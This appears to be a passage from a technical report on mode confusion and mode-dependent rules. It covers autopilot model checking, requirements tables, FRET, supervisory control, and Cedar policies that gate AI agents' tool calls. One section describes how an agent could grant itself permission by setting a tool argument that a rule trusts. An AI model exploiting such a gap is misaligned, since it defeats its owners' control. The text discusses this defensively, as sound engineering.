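In other words, the pilot should expect a level-off exactly when capture is armed or the autopilot is already leveling off. Rushby used a program called Murφ (pronounced "Murphy") to try the events in every possible order and test the invariant in each state. This technique is a form of model checking, an automatic search through all the states that a model can reach. It found a violation in 0.24 seconds on a 400-megahertz computer:

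| Event | Pitch mode | Capture armed | Pilot expects a level-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | VERT SPD | No | No |
| Pilot presses the capture button | VERT SPD | Yes | Yes |
| Aircraft nears the altitude | ALT CAP | No | Yes |
| Pilot selects VERT SPD | VERT SPD | No | Yes |

The invariant still holds after the third event, because the autopilot is in ALT CAP. It fails after the fourth, when the pilot expects a level-off that will not happen. The search found the essential sequence from the simulator without being programmed to look for it.

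The model contains no speeds, altitudes or climb rates. It allows impossible sequences, such as reaching an altitude before nearing it. This is acceptable for this kind of search because the model still includes all the real sequences. If the search returns an impossible sequence, the analyst can add detail to exclude it.

### Three attempts to repair the autopilot

Leveson and Palmer had already analyzed this incident by hand. They proposed keeping capture armed during ALT CAP and disarming it only when ALT HLD begins. If the captain turned the wheel in this design, capture would stay armed and the aircraft would still level off. Rushby made this change in the model and then two more, repeating the search each time:

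| Design | Sequence that caused a mismatch | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Capture stays armed until ALT HLD begins | Pilot arms capture, then selects ALT HLD | Pilot expects capture to stay armed, but it is disarmed |
| Selecting ALT HLD suspends capture without disarming it | Pilot arms capture, aircraft nears the altitude, pilot presses the capture button again | Pilot expects no level-off, but ALT CAP continues it |
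| The capture button also has no effect in ALT CAP | None | Belief and autopilot agree in all seven reachable states |

The first repair fixed the original overshoot but created another. If a pilot held an intermediate altitude and then resumed climbing, the aircraft would not stop at the selected altitude. The manual analysis had not reported this, although Leveson and Palmer warned that their repair might conflict with other goals. They also noted that the autopilot might switch rapidly back and forth between pitch modes. For example, if a pilot selected VERT SPD near the target altitude, the autopilot might immediately return to ALT CAP.

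The last repair succeeds partly because of how Rushby modeled the pilot. A single rule changes both the autopilot and the pilot's belief when the pilot presses the capture button, so disabling that rule in ALT CAP keeps both from changing. The model therefore assumes the pilot knows that the button no longer works. A real pilot might press it, believe the level-off was canceled, and be surprised when it continued. Pilots would need training or a clear signal from the autopilot to make the assumption realistic. Rushby chose this repair for simplicity and acknowledged that the best solution was not obvious.

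He also modeled a forgetful pilot by adding an event that can reverse the pilot's belief at any moment. As expected, this caused many mismatches. He then added a light that is on exactly when capture is armed, and had the modeled pilot check it before every action. He checked for mismatches only after the pilot's actions, because that is when a wrong belief could lead the pilot to expect the wrong result. The search then found none.

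This result assumes that pilots always look at the light. During the overshoot, the label "ALT" disappeared from one window of the real display when the autopilot disarmed capture. The captain turned the wheel a tenth of a second later, which is too little time to read and react to a display. Boeing's finding that pilots miss many highlighted mode changes is another reason to doubt that a light would be enough.

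### Searching flight guidance software without a model of the pilot

Researchers can also search the software for Leveson's design features without modeling what the pilot believes. Two groups tried this on flight guidance systems, which calculate the pitch and roll commands that an autopilot follows. One group was at NASA's Langley Research Center, and the other included the avionics company Rockwell Collins and the University of Minnesota.

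In the NASA study, *Analyzing Mode Confusion via Model Checking*, Lüttgen and Carreno (1999) looked for inconsistent behavior, ignored commands and indirect mode changes. To find ignored commands, they had the search program test a claim they expected to be false, that every crew command changes the system's state. Each time the program found a counterexample, they added it to a list of known exceptions and searched again. Once the claim held for all remaining cases, the list covered every ignored command in the model.

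Their model had 242 states and 14 possible events, giving 3,388 transitions, and Murφ searched it in less than two seconds. Two other model checkers could also search it. The researchers preferred this approach to an earlier analysis with PVS, a theorem prover (a program that helps a person construct a logical proof). The earlier analysis had wrongly identified some situations as sources of confusion, and extracting the relevant conditions from a failed proof took more time and a better understanding of the system.

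Joshi and colleagues used both a model checker and PVS. They found the model checker usually easier to use, but it returned only one counterexample at a time. PVS could show all the remaining cases together if the analyst had enough skill to interpret them.

One of their questions was how the system could enter ROLL, a default mode that pilots never select directly. They started with 19 known ways, but many of the descriptions were incomplete. For instance, pressing one switch while the mode annunciations were off should have led to ROLL, but did not if somebody pressed the heading switch at the same time. After correcting the descriptions, they found two more ways to enter ROLL. None of the 21 was surprising in hindsight, but people who knew the specification well had not been able to list them all.

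Joshi and colleagues also found a hidden mode, which affects how the system responds but which the operator cannot see. The captain and the copilot each have a flight director that displays guidance cues. When the captain turns one off, the mode annunciations may disappear or remain, depending partly on whether the copilot's flight director is on. The captain can check whether it is on only by looking at the copilot's display. Joshi and colleagues did not consider this example a serious hazard, but the same method could find more dangerous ones.

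PVS can also compare any two states of the system. A proof in PVS showed that different combinations of modes never produce the same annunciations. This rules out one form of missing feedback, but it cannot show that pilots will notice the difference.

The two studies identify features that might confuse someone, and pilots and human factors experts must then decide which ones matter. Rushby's method produces a more specific result, a sequence that contradicts a particular belief, but the analyst has to choose that belief first.

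### A formal definition of mode confusion

Bredereke and Lankenau (2002) define mode confusion in *A Rigorous View of Mode Confusion*, arguing that earlier researchers had used the term without a precise meaning. Their test case was Rolland, a computerized wheelchair that shares control with its user and avoids obstacles.

Their definition considers both what a system may do and what it may refuse to do. A trace is a sequence of events that can occur. A failure, in this technical sense, is a trace together with a set of events that the system may refuse afterwards. Let *W* be the system's behavior as the user perceives it and *B* the behavior the user expects, with both limited to what matters for safety. Mode confusion is absent only if:

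*traces*(*W*) ⊆ *traces*(*B*) and *failures*(*W*) ⊆ *failures*(*B*)

Under the first condition, nothing happens that the user considers impossible. Under the second, the system never fails to do something the user considers certain. Suppose the wheelchair will not move closer to a wall once it is within 70 centimeters. The belief that pushing the joystick always moves the chair forward then violates the second condition, while knowing that the chair may or may not move satisfies both.

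A mode is then a set of failures, meaning everything the system might do and refuse from that point on. Differences that don't affect safety are ignored, so steering angles of 30 and 35 degrees can belong to the same mode. This definition is similar to the one used for the database.

The definition is less strict than Rushby's invariant, which requires the pilot's belief to match the autopilot exactly. It allows users to be uncertain as long as they know what they are uncertain about. But by this definition, a user who expects that anything might happen is never confused, even though they cannot operate the system safely. Bredereke and Lankenau recognize part of this problem. They note that users cannot keep track of many possible behaviors for long, and recommend that the system signal any choice it makes internally.

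They also divide mode confusion into three types by cause, each of which calls for a different remedy:

| Cause | Example with the wheelchair | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect observation | The user can't see a wall behind the chair | Add a signal |
| Incorrect knowledge | The user doesn't know that the chair stops near walls | Improve the documentation and training, or simplify the system |
| Incorrect simplification | The user knows the rule but treats it as irrelevant to safety | Emphasize the safety-relevant rules in training |

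Hourizi and Johnson doubted that preventing mode confusion alone would reduce crashes. They saw the underlying problem as a "knowledge gap", in which operators do not perceive enough to keep track of the mode. Bredereke and Lankenau respond that their first category includes this case, because a distracted user may fail to register a signal. But the category does not help predict when users will be distracted, a question Bredereke and Lankenau leave to psychologists.

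### What these searches cannot predict

All methods that compare a system with an operator's mental model depend on describing that model accurately. Rushby suggested deriving it from training materials, then simplifying it to reflect how people tend to forget rarely used details. Rodriguez and colleagues used a pilot's guide, and Bredereke (2002), in a talk also titled *A Rigorous View of Mode Confusion*, reported using a user interview for the wheelchair. None of these sources can represent every operator. In the 737 simulator, three pilots knew all the ways to leave the approach mode and seven knew none, so a single model would have been wrong for many of them.

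Analysts can partly address this by repeating the search with several mental models. Rushby proposed testing what pilots have learned on one aircraft, such as the A320, against the behavior of another, such as the A340. Mismatches would show what to emphasize when pilots change aircraft. His method doesn't account for stress, limited attention or the difficulty of remembering the right model when it is needed.

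The model of the machine may also be wrong. Rushby did not know whether his rules matched the real MD-88 autopilot and intended them only to explain the method. A search that finds no mismatches therefore shows only that the two models agree.

A search is also limited because it can show that a mismatch is possible but not how often it will happen. It finds a sequence that requires events to coincide within a tenth of a second just as easily as one that occurs every day. Counting the results doesn't solve this problem, since several results can have the same cause. In *Finding Safety-Critical Causes of Mode Confusion Using Model Checking*, Byrnes and Sturton (2019) found 23 transitions with ambiguous outcomes in a vehicle specification, but only three underlying ambiguities caused them. They also found 52 transitions that violated at least one requirement for keeping the driver informed.

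Surveys and incident reports show that mode confusion is common. Joshi and colleagues cite an Australian survey of 1,268 pilots, published in 1999, in which 73 percent had accidentally selected a wrong mode. They also cite MIT researchers who found 184 incidents involving mode awareness in NASA's reporting system. Neither figure measures the risk per flight or shows which design needs repair first. Woods and Sarter add that pilots usually recover before a misunderstanding causes harm, so accident counts alone understate the problem.

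Simulator studies can estimate how often errors happen, but they miss rare ones. If a particular surprise occurred on 1 flight in 100, there would be about an 80 percent chance that it never occurred in a study of 22 independent flights. A model search can find that surprise, and researchers can then recreate it in a simulator to learn how many operators it affects.

### Including training and organization in the analysis

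In *System theoretic process analysis for identification of sources of mode confusion* (2023), Bishop, Harrington and colleagues, including Leveson, offer a broader method. It adapts System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a way to analyze risks from interactions among people, software and organizations. In STPA, analysts map who or what controls each part of a system and what feedback each controller receives. They then identify commands that would be unsafe in particular situations and ask why a controller might give them.

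The version for mode confusion focuses on each controller's process model, which is what a person believes or a program has recorded about the system. Bishop and colleagues applied it to the Boeing 777's autopilot to identify inappropriate feedback and ways to prevent confusion. In *The use of System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) on Novel Tiltrotor Aircraft*, Basnight (2024) used STPA to prevent mode confusion in tiltrotors, which switch between flying like a helicopter and like an airplane.

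For the MD-88 overshoot, analysts using STPA might identify selecting VERT SPD during ALT CAP as an unsafe command. They could then ask why the pilot would select it, whether the training explained that ALT CAP disarms capture, and whether the display gave enough warning. The answers could lead to requirements for the software, the display and the training. However, STPA does not automatically try every sequence of events, so analysts could still miss an interaction like the one the first repair introduced. A model search can test any change they propose to the mode logic against the pilot beliefs they have identified.

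## How can mode rules be written so that gaps and conflicts show?

Comparing a system with its operator's mental model, as Rushby did for the autopilot, helps little if the rules themselves put the system in two modes at once or in none. Owners can look for such faults before anyone operates the system, using two checks. Coverage means that every state falls in at least one mode. Disjointness means that no state falls in two. If the modes have the state conditions *c*₁, *c*₂, …, *c*ₙ, the checks are:

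- **Coverage:** *c*₁ ∨ *c*₂ ∨ … ∨ *c*ₙ = true
- **Disjointness:** *c*ᵢ ∧ *c*ⱼ = false for every pair of different modes *i* and *j*

Here ∨ means "or" and ∧ means "and". If the conditions pass both checks, every state has exactly one mode. We assumed this earlier when we introduced the function μ.

### The database with three flags

Suppose the policy checker for the four-mode database works out the mode from three true-or-false flags, which record whether the owner has declared a freeze, whether a migration is running, and whether the primary (the main copy of the database) is down. The obvious state conditions put the database in Frozen, Migrating or Recovering when the corresponding flag is set, and in Normal when no flag is set.

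| Freeze | Migration | Primary down | Modes that match | Actions on which they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | Normal | None |
| Yes | No | No | Frozen | None |
| No | Yes | No | Migrating | None |
| No | No | Yes | Recovering | None |
| Yes | Yes | No | Frozen, Migrating | Alter schema |
| Yes | No | Yes | Frozen, Recovering | Restore backup |
| No | Yes | Yes | Migrating, Recovering | Alter schema, restore backup |
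| Yes | Yes | Yes | Frozen, Migrating, Recovering | Alter schema, restore backup |

Coverage holds, but disjointness fails in the last four rows. The owner could tighten each mode's condition so that Frozen, for example, requires the freeze flag to be on and the other two to be off. The modes would then be disjoint, but coverage would fail because those four combinations would match no mode.

Many programs hide this problem by testing the flags one after another and stopping at the first match. Such a program always returns a single mode, but when more than one test would match, the order of the tests determines which mode it returns, and perhaps nobody chose that order deliberately.

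The problem grows quickly with the number of flags. Ten flags, each with its own mode, have 1,024 combinations, and 1,013 of them have two or more flags set.

The checker needs rules even for combinations of flags that can't occur in the real system, because the flags are records and can be out of date. For example, a migration can't run on a primary that is down. But if the primary fails in the middle of a migration, the program that should clear the migration flag may fail with it, leaving both flags set.

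### An outage during a freeze

Suppose an owner freezes the database on Friday for an audit and the primary fails on Saturday. The owner then only has to decide whether to allow a restore, which the Frozen rules forbid and the Recovering rules permit.

One repair is to give the modes a priority order, such as Frozen, then Recovering, then Migrating. This rule is short and always produces exactly one mode, but the same order has to suit every combination of modes. With Frozen first, the rule blocks Saturday's restore, which is a false denial if customers need the data back. Moving Recovering ahead of Frozen permits the restore, which is a false permit if it destroys what the auditors came to see.

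Default denial is simpler still. If the checker denies everything unless exactly one mode matches, it blocks even reading, which all the modes permit. A milder version permits an action only if every matching mode permits it. In this database, the milder version permits only reading in all four combinations, as Frozen does. Its results differ from those of the priority order that puts Frozen first in only one combination, a migration interrupted by an outage. Only the priority order permits a restore there.

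The owner can also create a combined mode, Frozen Outage, with its own row in the permission table. That row could deny the restore until the owner approves it, as the earlier table of mode changes requires for going from Frozen to Recovering. The approval would be a fourth flag, bringing the number of combinations to 16, so the owner would have to run both checks again. These checks would reveal, for instance, an approval left over from an earlier outage.

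A combined mode is worth the extra work for an outage during a freeze, because the owner can foresee the case and either error could cause serious problems. For a migration interrupted by an outage, giving Recovering priority is probably enough, since the migration can't continue anyway. Default denial is reasonable for combinations nobody has thought about, if the checker also alerts someone.

### Tables that a program can check

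Engineers working on aircraft and nuclear plants faced the same problem with far more conditions. The SCR (Software Cost Reduction) method, which Heitmeyer and her colleagues later automated, began with a 1979 requirements document for the A-7 aircraft's flight software. David Parnas, a software engineer, and others extended the method, and engineers used it for safety-critical parts of the Darlington nuclear plant in Canada.

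SCR gives each output of a system its own table, with a row for each mode or group of modes. In the example of the reactor cooling system, an operator can override the injection of coolant with a switch. This is the table for the injection:

| Pressure mode | Injection is off if | Injection is on if |
|---|---|---|
| High or Permitted | Always | Never |
| TooLow | Overridden | Not overridden |

A program checks each row separately. The conditions in a row must cover every case, and no two of them may be true together. In an example from Heitmeyer and colleagues, an engineer writes "Overridden" in both cells of the last row. When the pressure is too low, the table then doesn't specify whether the injection is on or off if nobody has overridden it, and requires it to be both if somebody has.

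In the database example, suppose the row for Recovering permits a restore if the backup is verified and denies it if the backup is known to be corrupt. The coverage check would show that neither condition covers a backup that nobody has tested.

Checking the table row by row keeps the amount of computation small. In principle, the time needed to test a logical formula can grow exponentially with its length, but dividing the states into modes breaks one long formula into many short ones. Checking by row also shows where an error is, because the program can report the row and the missing case.

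### What the checks found in the A-7 and TCAS II

Heitmeyer and colleagues tested their program on a revised version of the A-7 requirements. A team of computer scientists and a team of the engineers who maintained the software had already reviewed the document carefully.

The program first checked 36 tables of conditions, with 98 rows in total. It reported 19 errors, of which 17 were real, all of them gaps. Nine arose because the tables omitted the third of one variable's three possible values. Three more arose because the revised document divided steering into four phases instead of three, and nobody had updated some of the tables. An owner who adds a fifth mode to a database can easily make the same mistake.

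The reviewers had apparently caught the overlaps in these tables but not the gaps. Heitmeyer and colleagues explain that a reader can see an overlap from the table alone. To see a gap, the reader must also know every value a variable can take, and that information was elsewhere in the document or missing.

The program then checked the tables that specify when the software changes mode. These had 48 modes and 700 rows, and the program found 57 overlaps, 54 of them among the weapons modes. In one of the other three, the navigation system was in its Inertial mode at a latitude between 70 and 80 degrees when the Doppler signal became available. If certain other conditions also held, the tables allowed the system to switch to either of two modes. Some of the overlaps may be harmless, because the events involved might never happen.

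Both checks together took 245 seconds on a workstation of the time. For the Darlington plant, people did such checks by hand, on documents that weighed 40 kilograms. Certifying the plant cost more than $40 million. Inspecting the tables alone cost millions, according to *Tools for constructing requirements specifications* (Heitmeyer, Archer and colleagues, 2005). Parnas complained that the simple checks distracted reviewers from harder questions about safety.

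Mats Heimdahl and Nancy Leveson developed similar checks for TCAS II, the system that warns airline pilots of possible collisions. They used a different language, RSML, in which a table lists the conditions for each change of state. Their program checked that the specification gave a response to every possible input and that no input could lead to two different states. Heitmeyer and colleagues report that the program covered large parts of the TCAS II specification and found errors that an extensive manual review had missed.

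Neither check shows whether a rule is right. The A320's computers in Warsaw treated the aircraft as either on the ground or not, so their condition would have passed both checks even though the spoilers stayed locked. A table that permitted deletion in Recovering would also pass. The checks are quick enough to run after every policy change, and they leave reviewers more time to consider whether each cell is correct.

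### Rules in structured English

Many owners will write their rules in sentences before they put them in a table. Structured languages restrict those sentences so that each one names the mode it applies to. The best known is EARS, the Easy Approach to Requirements Syntax. Rolls-Royce and many other companies use it, according to *Just Formal Enough?* (Lúcio, Rahman and colleagues, 2017). An EARS rule for the database might read, "While the database is frozen, the policy checker shall deny schema changes." In EARS, "while" introduces a state and "when" introduces an event. Lúcio and colleagues built an editor that checks the terms in these sentences against a glossary, so a writer can't call the same mode "frozen" in one rule and "locked" in the next.

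NASA's FRET, the Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool, also translates each sentence into a logical formula. Giannakopoulou, Pressburger and colleagues give this autopilot example in *Formal Requirements Elicitation with FRET*: "in roll hold mode RollAutopilot shall always satisfy autopilot_engaged & no_other_lateral_mode". The opening words, "in roll hold mode", are the scope, which determines when the rule applies. A rule can also include a triggering condition and a timing such as "always", "eventually" or "within 3 seconds".

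The scopes have exact definitions in Conrad, Titolo and colleagues (2022), in *A Compositional Proof Framework for FRETish Requirements*. Suppose an hour's log of the database has one entry per minute, numbered 0 to 59, and the database is frozen from minute 10 to 19 and again from 40 to 49. The scopes then select these minutes:

| Scope | Minutes | Effect of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| in Frozen | 10–19 and 40–49 | Must hold |
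| not in Frozen | 0–9, 20–39 and 50–59 | Must hold |
| before Frozen | 0–9 | Must hold |
| after Frozen | 20–59 | Must hold |
| only in Frozen | 0–9, 20–39 and 50–59 | Must not hold |
| only before Frozen | 10–59 | Must not hold |
| only after Frozen | 0–19 | Must not hold |

The scope "after Frozen" begins when the first freeze ends and never stops, so it includes the whole second freeze. An owner who wrote "after Frozen mode, the database shall eventually accept writes" might not expect that.

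"In" and "only in" are also easy to confuse. A rule that a restore must be available in Recovering mode doesn't forbid restores in Normal mode. To forbid them, an owner could write "only in Recovering mode shall the database eventually satisfy restore_running". This rule forbids restores outside Recovering mode but doesn't require one inside it, so a complete policy may need both rules.

### A rule that changes meaning at the edge of a mode

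For a schema change that is still running when a freeze begins, the owner could write this rule:

`in Frozen mode, when change_running the database shall within 30 seconds satisfy change_stopped`

Suppose the change starts at 12:00:00 and the freeze begins at 12:05:00. In FRET, a condition triggers a rule when it becomes true inside the mode, or on entry if it is already true, so the change must stop by 12:05:30. A reading that covered only changes started during the freeze would miss the change the rule was meant for.

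The deadline applies only while the mode lasts. If the owner lifts the freeze at 12:05:20 while the change is still running, nobody has broken the rule. This makes sense here because the change no longer needs to stop.

The same feature does harm in another rule:

`in Recovering mode, when restore_finished the database shall within 5 minutes satisfy integrity_checked`

If an engineer returns the database to Normal one minute after the restore, the rule stops requiring the integrity check just as customers start using the restored data. The owner can prevent this by removing the rule's scope and putting the mode in its condition, so that the rule begins "when recovering & restore_finished". The deadline then still applies after the mode changes.

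Conrad and colleagues used the theorem prover PVS to prove that FRET's formulas match its definitions. A sentence therefore has a definite meaning in FRET, but the writer may have meant something else. According to Giannakopoulou and colleagues, developers needed help with these details at first but learned quickly because their rules followed recurring patterns. FRET also draws a diagram of each rule and lets users try it on invented sequences of events, which is a good way to examine the moments when the system enters or leaves a mode.

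Language models can draft such rules from ordinary English, but Mendoza, Mavridou and colleagues (2026) point out that the translations are often incorrect and people have to validate them. Their framework has the model write structured English as an intermediate step, which an owner can read more easily than a formula. An agent's draft of its own restrictions would need at least this much checking.

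### Rules that no checker can keep

A rule can be clear and still be impossible to follow, either alone or together with the other rules in a policy. FRET can test a set of rules for realizability, meaning whether any system could satisfy all of them however its environment behaves. *Capture, Analyze, Diagnose* (Katis, Mavridou and colleagues, 2022) presents this analysis. Supervisory control theory, an older branch of engineering, explains why such rules fail and how to find the best replacement.

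Ramadge and Wonham, in *The Control of Discrete Event Systems*, describe a system as a generator of events. A supervisor observes the events and can disable some of them, such as the start of a job. It can't disable uncontrollable events, such as a machine breaking down. Let *L* be the set of all event sequences the system can produce, *K* the set the owner wants to allow, and Σᵤ the set of uncontrollable events. Let *K̄* contain every sequence in *K* together with all its beginnings. A supervisor can confine the system to *K̄* without blocking anything in it only if:

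*K̄*Σᵤ ∩ *L* ⊆ *K̄*

Under the controllability condition, if the system has followed an allowed sequence and an uncontrollable event can happen next, the sequence that includes that event must also be allowed.

Consider the rule that no schema change may ever be in progress during a freeze. The checker can prevent a change from starting, but it can't prevent the owner from declaring or lifting a freeze, and it can't decide when a change finishes. The database has four states:

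| State | Schema change | Freeze | Possible events |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | No | Start → B, freeze → C |
| B | Yes | No | Finish → A, freeze → D |
| C | No | Yes | Start → D, lift → A |
| D | Yes | Yes | Finish → C, lift → B |

The best supervisor follows in four steps:

1. The rule forbids state D, so the supervisor must keep the database out of it.
2. In B, the owner can declare a freeze at any moment, which leads to D. The supervisor can't prevent that, so it must keep the database out of B as well.
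3. The database enters B from A when a change starts, and D from C in the same way. The supervisor must therefore disable "start" in both A and C.
4. The remaining uncontrollable events only move the database between A and C, so nothing else has to go.

The only way to guarantee this rule is never to change the schema, though the rule sounds reasonable. Even the least restrictive supervisor, which blocks no more than the rule requires, has to block every schema change, so a more sophisticated checker could not safely allow any.

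The owner has to change either the rule or the system. A weaker rule could forbid only starting a schema change during a freeze. State D would then be acceptable after a freeze in B, and the supervisor would disable "start" only in C. Alternatively, the owner could make the freeze controllable, as in the earlier table of mode changes, where the engineer on duty must approve a freeze during a migration. This preserves the original rule because the engineer can wait until the schema change has finished, but the owner cannot immediately freeze a migration that is going wrong.

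For larger systems, a program can carry out these steps. In one of Ramadge and Wonham's examples, a cat and a mouse move through a maze of five rooms with one-way doors. The supervisor can close every door but one. It must prevent the animals from meeting and make sure both can always return to their starting rooms. The animals can occupy 25 combinations of rooms, but the resulting supervisor needs only two states. Once either animal leaves its starting room, the supervisor shuts the other in its own.

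Ramadge and Wonham prove that a least restrictive solution always exists in their basic model, although it may permit nothing. Such a solution may not exist when messages take time to arrive, as they do between an agent, a checker and a remote database. The owner may then have to choose between solutions that each permit something the other forbids. Computing a solution is manageable for a given number of states, but the number of states grows exponentially with the number of components.

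Splitting a policy into several supervisors reduces the work but can introduce a conflict that no table of modes would show. Suppose one rule keeps a freeze in force until someone has restored the lost data, and another forbids restoring data until the freeze has ended. Either rule would work alone, but together they leave a database with lost data permanently frozen. Ramadge and Wonham call a system nonblocking if it can always complete its task, and they show that two nonblocking supervisors can block a system when they act together. An owner who combines rules from several departments should test for blocking separately.

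### What a monitor can enforce

A policy checker observes the agent's steps as they happen but can't foresee what the agent will do next. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* identifies which policies such a monitor can enforce if its only power is to stop a program that is about to break a rule.

Such a monitor can enforce only safety properties, which are rules that some "bad thing" must never happen. Any violation must be definite after finitely many steps, so that nothing the program does later can undo it. Schneider's example is a rule against sending messages after reading a file. The monitor needs two states, "no file read yet" and "file read", and it stops the program if it tries to send a message in the second state. The permission table for the database works the same way, with modes as the monitor's states. Basin et al. (2012) classify access rules that depend on past actions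 as enforceable.

A monitor can't guarantee that something good will happen. In Schneider's example, a shop must deliver after a customer has paid. The monitor can stop the shop from doing anything else first, but it can't make the shop deliver. In the database, a monitor can enforce "restore a backup only in Recovering" but not "restore the data after every outage", because an agent that hasn't restored anything yet could still do so later.

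Adding a time limit makes the rule a safety property. If the restore must happen within an hour, a violation is definite once the hour has passed without it. But the monitor still can't enforce the rule, because stopping the agent doesn't stop the clock. Schneider notes that a limit counted in program steps would be enforceable, since a stopped program takes no more steps. Basin et al. refine his result by separating actions the monitor can prevent from those it can only observe, much as Ramadge and Wonham do with events. The monitor can only observe the passing of time and outages.

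Schneider's result also shows that this kind of enforcement is biased toward denial. Stopping a program too often never breaks a safety property, so a monitor that blocks every action satisfies all of them. A false denial therefore never violates a policy made only of such rules. Combining several monitors keeps this bias, because the combination stops an action if any one of them would, so every conflict between rules becomes a refusal. This is the milder form of default denial from the freeze example. To protect actions that must stay possible, the owner has to list them separately and test that the policy permits them, beginning with the restore during an outage.

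Monitors that can also insert actions or suppress individual ones can enforce some policies beyond safety properties. An offshore platform's emergency shutdown already inserts an action when it starts the firewater pumps. Similarly, a database checker could start a restore by itself when the primary fails. A wrong outage flag would then do more damage, because the checker would overwrite good data even though no agent had proposed a restore.

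## What can policy languages for AI agents say about the mode of a system?

A policy checker can enforce a mode-dependent rule only if the rule's language has a way to refer to the mode. Companies and universities have recently built or adapted several policy languages for AI agents. These languages differ mainly in what a rule can test, such as the action the agent proposes, facts about the system, or what the agent did earlier.

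### What developers write in agent instruction files

Developers already write many conditional rules for their agents, usually in plain English. In *FAVA*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) examined public GitHub repositories containing a CLAUDE.md or AGENT.md guidance file and extracted the statements about what the agent may do. They chose AI agent projects created or actively maintained in 2026 and excluded inactive projects, stubs and projects with artificially inflated popularity.

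Ninety percent of the repositories had rules that depend on the order of actions, such as a ban on committing code before running the tests. More than 40 percent had nested or conditional rules, such as one that allows internet access only for queries to an official API.

These are shares of repositories, not of rules, so a project with one ordering rule counts as much as one with fifty. Zhang and colleagues also use the figures to argue for their own authorization system. More importantly, neither example depends on the mode of a system. Whether the agent has run the tests is part of its own history, and the address it wants to contact is part of the request. The study is good evidence that developers want rules about order, but it doesn't show how often they need a rule like "never change the schema during a freeze".

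### How Cedar reaches a decision

Cedar is an open-source policy language from Amazon Web Services (AWS). *Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a general language for permissions in applications, and AWS has since adopted it for agents. In AgentCore, AWS's platform for running agents, a gateway checks each tool call against the owner's policies before the tool runs. *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (AWS, 2026) announced the service in March.

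Each Cedar rule starts with its effect, either `permit` or `forbid`. Its scope then limits the rule to certain principals (who is asking), actions and resources. Optional conditions test attributes of these, or the context, a record of other facts about the request, such as the current time. Cedar handles a request as follows:

1. The application names the principal, action and resource, and supplies the context and any relevant data.
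2. Cedar selects the rules that could be relevant and evaluates them.
3. If any `forbid` rule applies, Cedar denies the request.
4. Otherwise, Cedar allows the request if at least one `permit` rule applies and denies it if none does.

Unlike in Agentao, the order of the rules doesn't matter. As in Claude Code, a permission can't create an exception to a prohibition, so an exception for one mode has to be written into the `forbid` rule.

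### The restore rule in Cedar

This rule lets an agent restore a backup of the four-mode database only in Recovering:

```
permit (
    principal == Agent::"db-agent",
    action == Action::"RestoreBackup",
    resource == Database::"customers"
)
when { context.mode == "Recovering" };
```

Three more rules complete the permission table. One permits reading in every mode, one permits writing and deleting in Normal, and one permits schema changes in Migrating. Frozen needs no rule of its own, because Cedar denies any action that no rule permits. If the owner added a fifth mode, the agent could only read in it until someone wrote more rules.

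A rule can also fail to evaluate, for example when it tests `context.mode` but the request contains no mode. Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues (2024), in *How We Built Cedar*, explain that Cedar then ignores the rule. Whether this is safe depends on how the owner wrote the policy. Suppose the owner had instead permitted the agent to do anything with the database and then added a prohibition:

```
forbid (
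    principal,
    action == Action::"RestoreBackup",
    resource == Database::"customers"
)
unless { context.mode == "Recovering" };
```

The two versions treat restores identically until the mode is missing:

| Mode in the request | `permit` only in Recovering | General `permit`, with `forbid` outside Recovering |
|---|---|---|
| Recovering | Allow | Allow |
| Normal | Deny | Deny |
| Missing | Deny | Allow |

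An outage could easily take down the program that reports the mode along with the database. The first version would then block a restore that might be needed, while the second would allow a restore in any mode, including Frozen. Cedar's source code has no other way to handle errors, although the developers debated alternatives, according to a comment in it.

Owners can guard against this by testing whether a fact is present before using it, as the personal blog One Cloud Please suggests. The condition would become `context has mode && context.mode == "Recovering"`, which is false when the mode is missing, so the prohibition stays in force. The blog also suggests that an application could refuse a request whenever Cedar reports an evaluation error.

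Cedar's validator can find this mistake in advance. It compares the rules with a schema, a description of the data each request may contain, and warns if a rule uses an optional fact without first checking that it is present. But it checks only the types of values, so if the schema describes the mode as text, the validator accepts a rule that forbids writes in the misspelled mode "Frozzen", and the rule never applies.

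### Where Cedar gets the mode

Cedar can't look up the mode, because its rules cannot read files or use the network. Its decision depends on the data the application supplies. If the application gives the mode as "Recovering" while the database is serving customers, the restore rule permits the restore. According to Cedar's security documentation, the application's developers are responsible for keeping attackers from modifying the context.

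The mode has to come from a source the agent doesn't control. This is easy to get wrong on AgentCore, which passes the arguments of a tool call to the rule as `context.input`, because the agent chooses those arguments. If the restore tool had an argument called `mode` and the rule tested `context.input.mode`, the agent could give itself permission by setting `mode` to "Recovering".

The owner can also record the mode as an attribute of the database and test `resource.mode`. This suits a company with many databases, because each can have its own mode. But the owner still has to keep the agent from editing the attribute.

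To make the evaluation itself reliable, Disselkoen and colleagues wrote a model of Cedar in Lean, a language in which a computer checks proofs, and proved that a `forbid` rule always overrides a `permit` rule. They also ran millions of random tests comparing the model with the working program. The proofs exposed 4 bugs in the validator, and testing exposed 21 more in various parts of Cedar. This work makes a coding error like the one in the Therac-25 less likely in Cedar, but it can't correct a failed sensor or a poor proxy for the mode.

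### Comparing two versions of a policy

Cedar can also check whether changing a policy would change the decision on any request. It translates the old and new rules into a logical formula that is true for any request one version allows and the other denies. An SMT solver, a program that searches for values that make a formula true, then looks for such a request. If none exists, the two versions are equivalent. Otherwise, the solver returns an example. In tests by Cutler and colleagues, translating and solving this kind of problem took 75 milliseconds on average.

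In one example, a developer rewrites the rules of a to-do list application. The old rules prevent interns from creating lists. The new rules also prevent them, by accident, from seeing the lists they own. The solver returns an intern's request that the two versions treat differently.

Suppose an engineer wants to allow restores of the database in the combined mode Frozen Outage, and changes the condition to "any mode except Normal and Migrating", forgetting that this includes Frozen. The solver might return a restore in Frozen. If the mode is ordinary text, it might instead return a restore in a mode that doesn't exist, such as an empty string. That example is also useful, because it shows that the new rule permits restores whenever the mode is garbled.

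The same comparison can find conflicts that Cedar otherwise resolves silently. An owner can compare the policies with and without one `forbid` rule. Any request that gets a different decision is one that another rule permits and only that `forbid` rule blocks. The owner can then decide whether the request, such as a restore during a freeze, should be blocked.

### Rules about earlier calls

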